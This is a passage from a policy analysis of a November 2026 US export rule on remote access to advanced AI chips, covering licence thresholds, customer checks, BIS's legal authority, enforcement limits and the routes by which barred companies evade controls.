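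BIS adds up the access at "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them, so operators cannot stay under the threshold by spreading customers across these sites. A digital link is enough, so the sites can be in different countries. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves covered customers from the rest.

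The rule also covers access through an intermediary. If a Japanese software firm rents chips to train a model for a company in Shanghai, the data centre operator is providing compute "for" the Shanghai company even though its contract is with the Japanese firm. Holland & Knight reports that BIS extends this to customers that supply AI models to covered companies. The operator therefore has to ask its larger customers what they will do with their models, information that most of them would regard as confidential.

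The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre in Spain buys chips for European customers and later rents them to Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. The data centre's owner or operator must apply for it, even if another company imported the chips. WilmerHale notes that the provision has no exception for data centres run by American companies.

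A supplier that sells chips without a licence must warn the recipient that later use of them may require one. According to Jones Day, the supplier must explain that a licence will be necessary if the chips later provide covered companies with compute above the threshold, and that whoever puts them to that use must get it. The notice makes it hard for an operator to claim later that it had never heard of the rule.

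BIS made one exception, for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as the software that chooses the next video in an app. A Chinese video company could therefore use more than 760 H100s abroad to recommend clips, provided that someone reports the arrangement to BIS. It could not also use those chips to generate clips, even for an hour a day, because the exception covers only systems designed and used exclusively for recommendations. An operator that cannot see its customer's code will find it hard to verify exclusive use, and the customer could switch the chips to training a language model overnight. The operator should at least watch for the steady, heavy traffic between chips that is typical of training.

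### The KYC duty

As in the 2024 proposal for cloud providers, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot escape the duty by deciding not to ask. A seller that wants to show it lacked knowledge must also obtain information about the data centre's checks on its own customers and be able to give it to BIS. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS treats this as a red flag and will presume that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the problem before the sale. The government would ordinarily have to show what a seller knew, but here it may only have to show that the seller received no adequate answer and shipped the chips anyway.

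BIS's January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, had already made customer checks against unauthorized remote access a licence condition for certain chip exports to China. The November rule makes similar checks necessary for sales to data centres almost anywhere.

The licence test depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the seller must also ask whether people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control the customer. National Law Review reports that BIS wanted to prevent companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

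| Hypothetical customer | Does its access count towards the threshold? | What the data centre should find out |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of a company with headquarters in Shanghai | Yes, because of its ultimate parent | The full chain of ownership |
| Singapore company, 40 percent owned by an investor in Beijing | Not on the strength of the shareholding alone | Who owns the other 60 percent, who appoints the board, and whether the investor acts for a Chinese company |
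| French company with a sales office in Shanghai | Not because of the office | Whether it is renting the compute for a covered company |
| Japanese firm training a model for a company in Shanghai | Yes, because the access is for a covered company | Who will receive the model |

A Chinese shareholder is therefore a reason to ask more questions, but does not by itself mean that a licence is needed. It is still unclear whether control counts as well as ownership. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include control, in which case the second customer in the table would be covered if the investor effectively ran the company. Jones Day describes the licence test itself as covering companies that people in D:5 countries own or control. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious data centre should treat control as enough to require a licence, but should not turn away every customer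 with a Chinese investor.

The data centre does not necessarily have to hand over its customer list, because BIS asks for information about the checks. A careful seller's file might contain:

- a list of the operator's sites and the links between them
- the total TPP at those sites, and the TPP available to covered customers
- a description of how the operator traces owners and ultimate parents, with a few anonymized cases
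- the operator's answer on customers who rent for someone else or resell
- a promise to report changes, and a copy of the notice about later uses

An independent auditor could confirm the figures without naming anyone. But BIS has not endorsed any form of evidence, and the presumption also applies to a data centre that cannot answer. An operator bound by confidentiality clauses or privacy law could therefore lose access to chips even if it has never served a Chinese company. It would need to renegotiate those clauses before placing its next order.

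### Two sites and 800 chips

Suppose Chinese companies rent 500 H200 chips in a European operator's Lisbon data centre and 300 in its Madrid data centre. National Law Review gives a TPP of 15,832 for each H200, the same as for an H100.

- Lisbon: 500 × 15,832 = 7,916,000
- Madrid: 300 × 15,832 = 4,749,600
- Both sites: 12,665,600

Each site is well under the threshold of 12 million. If the operator's software moves jobs between the sites and keeps copies of customers' data at both, the sites are linked, and their total exceeds the threshold by 665,600. The operator could rent at most 757 H200s to these customers without exceeding it, so it would have to take back 43.

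If the operator orders 200 more chips for German customers in Madrid, the seller needs a licence for these too, because the test covers the data centre that receives the chips as well as the customers who will use them. A small amount of Chinese business can therefore delay an operator's whole expansion. This gives operators a stronger reason to drop Chinese customers than a rule covering only the chips those customers use would.

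The operator can reduce the Chinese companies' share by 43 chips, apply for a licence, or stop running the sites as one. Separating the sites would bring each back under the threshold, but it would also prevent a customer from using all 800 chips as a single pool. That might not matter to a customer that only wants to serve a finished model.

The recommender exception may lower the total. If one of the Chinese customers uses 100 of the chips only to recommend products in an online shop, excluding them gives 700 × 15,832, or about 11.1 million. Holland & Knight describes the exception as covering compute provided exclusively for recommender systems, which suggests that the operator can exclude those 100 chips. WilmerHale describes it as applying when the data centre provides compute only for such a system, which could mean that it doesn't cover a data centre with other uses. The operator should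 ask BIS before leaving the chips out.

An operator can also cross the threshold by upgrading its hardware, even without new customers. A site that rents 340 H200s to Chinese companies provides about 5.4 million TPP. If it replaces them with the same number of Nvidia's B200s, at 36,000 TPP each, it provides 12.24 million. Operators therefore need to recalculate before every upgrade.

### Services that already existed

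Many data centres were already serving Chinese companies when BIS published the rule. Those providing "significant" compute have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". BIS did not define "significant" for this purpose, but WilmerHale thinks it probably means the same 12 million TPP.

Operators must receive a licence by the deadline, not just apply for one. Under a long-standing executive order, the government has up to 90 days to decide an export application or refer it to the president. An operator that spent a month tracing its customers' owners before applying could easily miss the deadline through no fault of its own. BIS will accept public comments on the rule until 19 January, which leaves it 29 days to make any change before the deadline.

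WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify the prohibition that these licences would lift. A data centre that continues to serve the same customers on the same chips has not exported anything or changed how the chips are used. The practical threat is therefore the loss of future chips, so an operator that plans to double in size next year has more to lose than one with a full building and no plans to grow.

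Sellers received a shorter transition. Shipments already on their way on 19 November could continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

### Five countries with an extra licence

BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. It considers the risk of diversion to barred users unacceptably high in these countries, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. When BIS reviews an application, it considers how good the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. A data centre in Thailand that follows the rules may therefore wait longer for a licence if Thai customs enforces export controls poorly.

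Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates among the countries newly subject to a licence requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies. The other firms do not list it. They may be describing the same rule differently, since the Emirates already belonged to a group of countries for which BIS was restoring an older licence requirement.

The five-country requirement does not apply if the final recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any other end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. It is due on the first business day of the next month, so a supplier that ships on the last day of a month may have only one day to file.

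BIS will learn from these reports where American-owned chips are, but the reports do not have to include how much compute each remote customer rents. Under this provision, an American cloud company can import chips into Malaysia without a licence, but it may still need one under section 744.24 if it serves too many Chinese companies there.

| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Get a licence for chips going to a data centre above the threshold | Anyone supplying or transferring the chips | Before the transaction |
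| Obtain and keep information about the data centre's customer checks | The same supplier | Before the transaction |
| Warn the recipient about later changes of use | Supplier that sells without a licence | With the transaction |
| Get a licence to start serving covered companies above the threshold | Data-centre owner or operator | Before the change |
| Get a licence to continue an existing service above the threshold | Data-centre operator | By 17 February 2027 |
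| Report use of the recommender exception | Exporter | When relying on it |
| Get a licence for chips going to the five countries | Supplier, unless the recipient is American-owned | Before the transaction |
| Report sales to American-owned recipients in those countries | Supplier | Monthly |

### Whether BIS had the authority

For years BIS told companies that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) dates this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Cloud companies built their compliance systems on that opinion.

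In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items in addition to their export, re-export and transfer (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). BIS could also issue licences and impose penalties for remote access. A Senate version has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, but the Senate has not passed it.

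WilmerHale reports that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. That support is now awkward for BIS, which had little reason to back a new law if the existing one already covered remote access. If the existing law did not cover it, BIS has taken a power that Congress was still debating.

BIS can answer that the rule does not regulate a service, because a licence under section 744.24 is for the chips. BIS has long restricted exports according to what the buyer will do with the goods, and its regulations count a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as a transfer. On this view, a data centre that begins renting to Chinese companies changes the use of its chips, just as a factory changes the use of civilian machine tools if it starts making missiles with them.

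This argument is strongest for new sales, where chips cross a border and the seller knows what they are for. It is weaker when an operator that already owns the chips signs another customer, because the chips stay in the same place and do the same work, and only the customer changes. Calling this a transfer of the chips comes close to regulating the rental, which BIS said for years it could not do. The argument is weaker still when applied to the 90-day licence for existing services, where even the customer stays the same.

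A court may not settle the question soon. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's work from most of the usual procedures for challenging a regulation. A company could still argue that BIS exceeded its powers, perhaps while defending itself against a penalty. But few companies that depend on BIS for licences will want to be the first to do so, and most will probably comply in the meantime despite doubting the rule's legal basis.

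### Whether earlier deals broke the law

The older licence requirement of November 2023, in section 744.23, covers advanced chips exported "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of the same countries. By June 2026 BIS had issued guidance confirming that this requirement still applied. Holland & Knight (2026) described confusion at the time, which a decision by the Government Accountability Office had made worse.

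According to the introduction to the November rule, the older requirement "is not, and has never been" limited to chips delivered to such companies. BIS now says the requirement also covered chips for a data centre in which a covered company was the buyer, or the remote user of more than half of the total compute. BIS advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

The words can be read this way, since people often buy things "for" someone who never takes possession of them. But BIS's earlier statements suggested otherwise. The 2009 opinion was still its published position on computing services, and BIS had backed a bill to give it power over remote access. Its May 2025 guidance warned about foreign data centres that train AI models for Chinese customers, but only where the seller or provider knew of a link to weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A reader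 could reasonably have concluded that ordinary commercial rentals were lawful. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deals "contestable", and National Law Review treats the claim that the prohibition is old as a joke.

American courts generally expect an agency to give fair notice of what it forbids before it punishes anyone. A company that relied on the 2009 opinion would therefore have a good defence against a penalty, but it might prefer not to test that defence. The maximum civil penalty for an export violation is at least twice the value of the transaction. If a seller supplied 1,000 chips at $30,000 each to a data centre where a Chinese company used 600 of them, the maximum would be at least $60 million. BIS normally reduces penalties for companies that report themselves, but reporting helps to establish that the deal was illegal.

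Companies in this position should first check whether any covered customer ever used more than half of a data centre they supplied. Many will find that none did, and they can keep the calculation on file. Those that find such a customer need legal advice before selling to the same data centre again, because after 19 November nobody can claim to be unaware of BIS's interpretation.

### What followed the rule

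Nvidia had begun to limit its customers before BIS acted. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that earlier in November the company told data-centre operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. The figure fits BIS's reading of the older requirement, that a covered company may not use more than half of the compute.

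Nvidia's policy is far too loose for the new requirement. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could follow the policy and still rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 65 times the threshold. The policy may not guarantee compliance with the older requirement either, if "business" means revenue. An operator that rented 55 percent of its chips to a Chinese company at a 22 percent discount would still earn just over 51 percent of its revenue from other customers. Nvidia and other sellers need to ask for total processing performance (TPP) figures for each site.

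Governments in the affected region also have a reason to respond, because the Commerce Department plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) lists import restrictions and the blacklisting of companies among the possible consequences. According to Legal 500, a country could also lose its status within the export-control system. Malaysia's trade minister had announced the planned disclosure of chip imports and electricity use the week before the rule came out. A disclosure law would help Malaysia show that it cooperates, which is one of the things BIS considers when it reviews licences.

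Congress could end the argument about authority by passing the Remote Access Security Act, either alone or as part of the annual defence bill, which often carries unrelated measures. Neither route looked quick. The House passed its defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, but a Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with a Senate committee's version. If the current Congress ends in January 2027 without passing the Act, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

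### Whether BIS can enforce it

The licensing work looks manageable. BIS expects about a hundred extra applications a year. If four departments each spent 40 hours on every application, the total would be 16,000 hours a year, or the work of about eight full-time staff.

Finding companies that should have applied will be much harder. Congress gave BIS $191 million for fiscal year 2024, and more since, to run export controls on everything from machine tools to missile parts. The 2024 sum is roughly the cost of renting the H100s for one training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote that BIS had a single export-control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. If the region had 300 data centres worth inspecting and one officer could visit two a week, visiting them all once would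 take about three years.

A visit would also reveal less than it does for most exports. An inspector who finds that a machine tool is missing has strong evidence of a violation, but at a data centre all the chips may be in place while a barred company uses them from Shanghai. BIS needs customer contracts, ownership records and usage logs to prove that. The operator holds these records, and the host country's law may restrict what the operator can show to a foreign official.

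BIS has tried to solve this problem by making sellers do much of the checking. Only a few companies supply chips and servers in large quantities, and they need BIS's goodwill for their own licences. If Nvidia refuses to ship until a data centre's operator identifies its customers, BIS does not have to send an inspector. The arrangement resembles correspondent banking, where a foreign bank follows American rules because it would otherwise lose its dollar account. It has the same weakness, since the seller usually sees only what the operator chooses to show it.

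Sellers have another reason not to be thorough, because they lose a sale when a customer fails the check. BIS could counter this by asking sellers for a random sample of their files each month and comparing the answers across sellers. An operator that told one supplier it had no Chinese customers and told another it had Chinese customers using 500 chips would be easy to spot. The rule requires sellers to be able to produce this information on request, but not to submit it routinely, so BIS can use the files only if it asks for them.

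Companies must also believe that BIS will act. It abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule four months after issuing it, and other parts of the government wrote the November rule, which is still open to revision, so some operators may decide to wait. The first real test is 17 February 2027, when BIS will have to restrict the supply of chips to data centres that kept their Chinese customers without a licence, or give more of them time. BIS should publish how many operators had applied by then. If very few had, the rest probably either dropped those customers or decided to take the risk, and BIS would need to find out which.

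## How customers escape the checks

A chip seller or compute provider can check only the customers it knows about. A barred company can put another name on the contract, rent where no rule applies, split its work among several providers, or get chips of its own. Some of the best-known cases broke no clear rule at the time, but supervisors can learn from them which facts reveal a hidden customer.

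### Subsidiaries and shell companies

When a rule depends on where a customer is based, a barred company can sign the contract through a subsidiary in another country. Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*, a republished Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a Chinese developer that rented about 300 servers in Malaysia. In March 2025, four of its engineers flew there from Beijing with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives in their suitcases.

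The developer first used the data centre through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began auditing end users more strictly, the data centre's operator asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead, which both sides thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer then registered one in Kuala Lumpur. A supervisor should be suspicious when a new company takes over another customer's servers, data or staff. An operator can easily see such a takeover, but here the operator had suggested it, so an auditor would need to compare the old and new contracts with the access logs.

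A shell company's stated business may also give it no reason to make the purchase. In November 2025 US prosecutors charged four people over the alleged export of 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China. The buyer was a Florida company called Janford Realtor, which prosecutors said had never taken part in a property deal. A seller that asked why an estate agent needed AI chips might have stopped the order.

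Shareholdings do not always show who has influence over a company. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, describes a web of ultimate beneficial owners, some with possible ties to China, behind the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, lent Megaspeed money in 2024 through a Malaysian company that pledged its entire business as collateral. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted restricted chips. The loan may have been an ordinary investment, but a lender with a claim on a whole business can influence it greatly without owning a share. Providers should therefore ask large customers for their main lenders as well as their owners.

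They should also get the answers from someone other than the customer, because a field experiment with company-formation firms suggests that a certificate of incorporation is weak evidence of who is behind a company.

### Resellers and intermediaries

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, got access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a chain of companies that each dealt only with the next. According to PC Gamer, which summarises another Wall Street Journal investigation, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. A third of Aivres' parent company belonged to Inspur, a Chinese company which the United States had blacklisted in 2023. Aivres sold 32 racks of servers for about $100 million to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, which made them available to INF Tech.

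PC Gamer says the chips reached China, but Tom's Hardware reports that they were with an operator in Jakarta and that lawyers considered the arrangement legal. Under BIS's later reading of its 2023 rule, the arrangement's legality would depend on whether INF Tech used more than half of the data centre's compute.

Tan (2026) judges in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. At 40 percent utilisation, the chips could perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about eight weeks and 10<sup>26</sup> in about 18 months. INF Tech could therefore train a model that the EU presumes to pose systemic risk, but would fall far behind developers with 100,000 chips. The chips have a combined TPP of about 83 million, seven times the November threshold, so a similar sale now needs a licence.

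Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* reports that Indosat bought the chips only after it had found a Chinese customer. That order of events was the best clue. A seller could have asked Indosat whether it already had a customer for the new racks, since few operators spend $100 million on equipment without one. If the seller had also required a copy of the main terms of that customer's deal, Indosat would have had to disclose the customer or lie in writing.

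A supervisor who relied on billing addresses would not know where chips had gone. According to a JPMorgan report cited by NDTV Profit, the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8 to 22 percent after the US controls took effect. The increase doesn't prove that anyone diverted chips, because many multinational companies have invoices sent to Singapore for equipment they use elsewhere.

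### Clouds outside the rule's reach

Large Chinese companies have had little need to hide their identity, because they could rent openly from foreign clouds. Press reports claim that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained its Doubao models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The research firm SemiAnalysis has described ByteDance as the largest customer of the American cloud company Oracle. SemiAnalysis expects their biggest shared cluster, also in Southeast Asia, to reach the equivalent of perhaps 250,000 Nvidia B300 chips. That would be more than 1,000 times the threshold in the November rule.

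In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to Tan. Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's capacity under contracts of five to seven years. These contracts will be expensive to cancel, so many operators will have a strong reason to seek licences or delay before the February deadline.

Under the November rule, Oracle could need a licence for its next delivery of chips if it served ByteDance from Malaysia, but not if it did so from Texas. Tan thinks Chinese companies have probably preferred foreign data centres because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on US soil. That preference could change if foreign operators turn them away, so Tan recommends closing the foreign and domestic routes at the same time.

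Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much American cloud compute Chinese companies use. King (2026) calculates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of US cloud compute could already be adding over 60 percent to China's AI compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a KYC scheme to find out how Chinese companies use this compute, whether or not it wants to stop them.

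Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, shows how a customer can move from one country to another. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, claimed on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and was using them in Thailand, probably for training. Moonshot did not comment at the time, according to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026). No court has tested his allegation.

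Unnamed sources told CNBC that Moonshot then kept looking for chips in Europe. One mentioned clusters of 8,000 or more. Two thought Moonshot mainly wanted to serve its model to users, and a third also knew of interest in training. None reported a completed deal.

In November 2026, Moonshot reportedly abandoned a $150 million contract for B300 chips in Indonesia after BIS published its rule. It had agreed to pay about 50 percent in advance, when such contracts usually require around 15 percent, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). An unusually large deposit is worth asking about because it can mean that both sides expect a regulator to end the contract, though start-ups with poor credit may also have to pay early.

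The cancellation is early evidence that the rule changes behaviour, though the report relies on two unnamed people. Moonshot may not have less compute as a result, since it could rent elsewhere. The provider still has the chips, or its order for them, and needs another customer.

### Splitting a job among providers

A customer can try to stay under a threshold by renting a small cluster from each of several providers. Tan warns that foreign companies could hide their total compute this way, but nobody appears to have documented a real case. One reason is that the chips in an ordinary training run must exchange a lot of data, which is harder when they are spread across providers.

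In the usual training method, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on different examples. After every step, the groups combine their proposed changes to the weights so the copies stay identical. For a model with 72 billion weights at two bytes each, one set of changes is 144 gigabytes. A data-centre link of 400 gigabits a second can carry it in about three seconds, while a home connection of 100 megabits a second needs more than three hours. If each step takes ten seconds of computing, chips linked by the home connection would spend almost all their time waiting. Each copy of the largest models must also be spread over many chips, which have to exchange data even faster.

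Newer methods let the groups work alone for longer. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind had eight groups each take hundreds of steps before combining their changes. The result matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication. In the 72-billion-weight example, the groups would exchange data every 83 minutes instead of every ten seconds. Each exchange would take about two minutes over a ten-gigabit connection, which a commercial data centre can easily provide, and less if the changes were compressed.

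Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread out, because much of the work is generating answers. A distant computer can do this with a recent copy of the weights and send back only the text. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used this approach in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, on computers in many places.

The largest training runs over the public internet are still small. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, from 2024, had 10 billion weights and took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to train. Covenant-72B, which a group of contributors finished in March 2026, had 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By the standard formula of six operations per weight per token, it took about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. That is about a twentieth of the EU's threshold and roughly a thousandth of the 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that Epoch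 AI estimates for Grok 4, a frontier model of 2025.

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year, and a thousandfold gap would close in about five years. Epoch AI doubted that the faster trend would last, because volunteers would have to assemble an enormous number of chips. But in October 2025 it had found that a single company with its own fibre links could run a ten-gigawatt training job across about two dozen sites.

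A barred company renting from commercial clouds would fall somewhere between the volunteers and that company, with good connections but a need to avoid attention at every site. To get 10,000 H100s without any site passing the November threshold, it would need at least 14 data centres with no other covered customers. BIS's linked-data-centre test adds up sites that share resources, but rival operators may not know that a customer has connected their machines. They could look for regular, similarly sized bursts of data sent to the same few outside addresses. Backups can look similar, so a provider should ask the customer for an explanation before cutting off service.

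### Smuggled chips

Compute providers may never check the people who use smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure is the median estimate, and it equals about 3 percent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

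Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways and combined the results. It first added up alleged diversions, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false reports and undetected cases to get a median of about 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the likely number of Chinese sellers by their sales and got about 700,000. The similar results are encouraging, but the two estimates rely on some of the same cases. The combined result also depends heavily on the share of smuggling that becomes public, which Epoch AI could only place between 10 and 80 percent.

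Earlier estimates overlap with Epoch AI's. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. They found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Among the server listings that gave a stock figure, the average was about 1,200. Sellers may exaggerate their stock or advertise the same chips twice. Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so the similar results are not fully independent.

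Customs records provide separate evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Differences in how customs officers classify or value goods could explain some of the gap. C4ADS looked for shipments that openly named restricted chips and found 50, worth about $13.4 million, so searching for declared chips evidently finds only a small part of the trade.

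Courts have confirmed much less than the estimates suggest. The owner of Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to Epoch AI, 1,776 H100s reached China in that case. Prosecutors in Singapore charged three men in February 2025 with deceiving server suppliers about where equipment would go. Epoch AI counts about 15,600 chips worth $390 million in the two schemes it links to Singapore.

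In the largest case, US prosecutors in March 2026 charged people connected with the server maker Supermicro, including an executive, but not the company. They allege that the defendants sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a pass-through company for delivery to China. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025 alone. The buyer had too little space to store or use the servers it ordered, which could have alerted a seller much earlier. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants set up dummy servers to deceive inspectors, so counting machines during a visit is not enough.

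Megaspeed also drew attention because of missing chips. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth $4.6 billion, but Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites listed the equivalent of only about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Some could have been in storage or at sites Nvidia had not yet visited, and under Epoch AI's model, it is possible that none went to China. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls.

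American authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. They asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department later took over the criminal inquiry. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. During that time, other suppliers could have sold to Megaspeed without seeing a public warning.

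The listing may also be weaker than it looks. Chris McGuire, a former US official, argues that it will hardly affect Megaspeed's purchases, because the department left out a provision that extends such listings to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says, however, that another rule already covers advanced chips made abroad, and that officials will now normally refuse Megaspeed a licence. The omission therefore matters mainly for less powerful chips.

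### Owning the hardware

Developers that run their own data centres, with no outside provider to check them, are the most important gap in rules meant to find frontier training, because owning chips is legal and some of the largest developers already work this way. The estimates for December 2025 in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) show how much compute each of five developers used:

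| Developer | Compute used, in H100-equivalents | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Its own |

OpenAI and Anthropic account for 2.9 million of the 6.1 million total, so outside providers supplied about 48 percent. If every estimate were at the edge of its range, the share could be as low as about 30 percent or as high as about 64 percent. Even at 64 percent, a check that applies only to rentals would miss a large part of frontier computing.

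Some of the rented half comes from providers that are not independent of their customers. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, built its Project Rainier campus in Indiana for the company. The campus held about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and without it the rented share falls to about 40 percent. Amazon knows who its customer is but, like Microsoft with OpenAI, it would have to report on a company in which it holds a large financial stake.

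The share also changes as developers make new deals. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Counting Colossus 1 alone as rented instead of owned would raise the share from 48 to about 53 percent. The share could fall again, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both interested in owning more of their compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

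A data centre of this size is hard to hide. It needs planning permission, a large power connection and chips from a few suppliers, and researchers can watch its construction in satellite images. A regulator can therefore find the owner, but it would not know what the owner was training. The 2023 executive order dealt with this by requiring anyone with a very large cluster to report it. A new law could do the same, and also require owners to send the regulator the usage records that a compute provider would keep. An independent inspector should then compare those records with the site's power use.

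A Chinese company could also design its own chip and have a foreign factory make it. The National Law Review (2026) reports that the November rule narrowed this route by adding a licence requirement that depends on who designed the chip. But no American check applies to a chip that a Chinese company designs, makes and uses in China.

### Comparing the remedies

A shared register would help providers recognise a customer that rents from several of them, if each entry gave the customer's ultimate parent and the amount of compute rented. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a register could cover most of it with very few members. But Moonshot reportedly went to smaller clouds that specialise in AI chips. If the register left those clouds out, customers who wanted to avoid detection could rent from them instead.

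Duties on resellers, such as naming large customers and accepting audits, work only if the seller is willing to lose business by enforcing them. Megaspeed became an official Nvidia partner and bought billions of dollars' worth of equipment before Nvidia stopped selling to it. Sellers should therefore have to tell the regulator when they drop a customer, so that the regulator can warn others within days.

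Chip location checks would make smuggling harder. A server at a known address sends a message to the chip, which returns a signed answer. Data travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds can be no more than 200 kilometres away. A round trip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it seem closer because the answer cannot travel any faster. A dummy server could not answer in the chip's place because it could not sign the answer.

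Someone could still fool the check by extracting the chip's secret key and using it in another machine near Singapore. A chip with no outside connection could not respond, so the regulator would have to decide how long an owner could keep a chip offline. The largest weakness is that INF Tech's chips in Jakarta would have passed every time, because they were where they were supposed to be.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. Members of Congress want to add provisions from several chip-control bills to the annual defence law, including the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks. The updated AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. This ban would cover cases that a location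 check misses, but someone would still have to identify the customer.

Allied rules would let local inspectors do that work with powers that American officials lack abroad. Singapore brought its 2025 prosecution under its own fraud law, and its investigators could search premises and question witnesses. Agreement will be difficult because host countries would give up revenue and might resent American control over data centres on their soil. Tan also warns that strict checks could push foreign operators towards Chinese chips, and that China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, as it did in 2025. Chinese suppliers have few chips to export for now, so the United States has more influence over these operators than it may have in a few years.

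| Route | Shared register | Duties on resellers | Chip location checks | Allied rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiaries and shells | Useful if entries name the ultimate parent | Useful if the reseller checks owners and lenders | No effect | Give investigators access to local company records |
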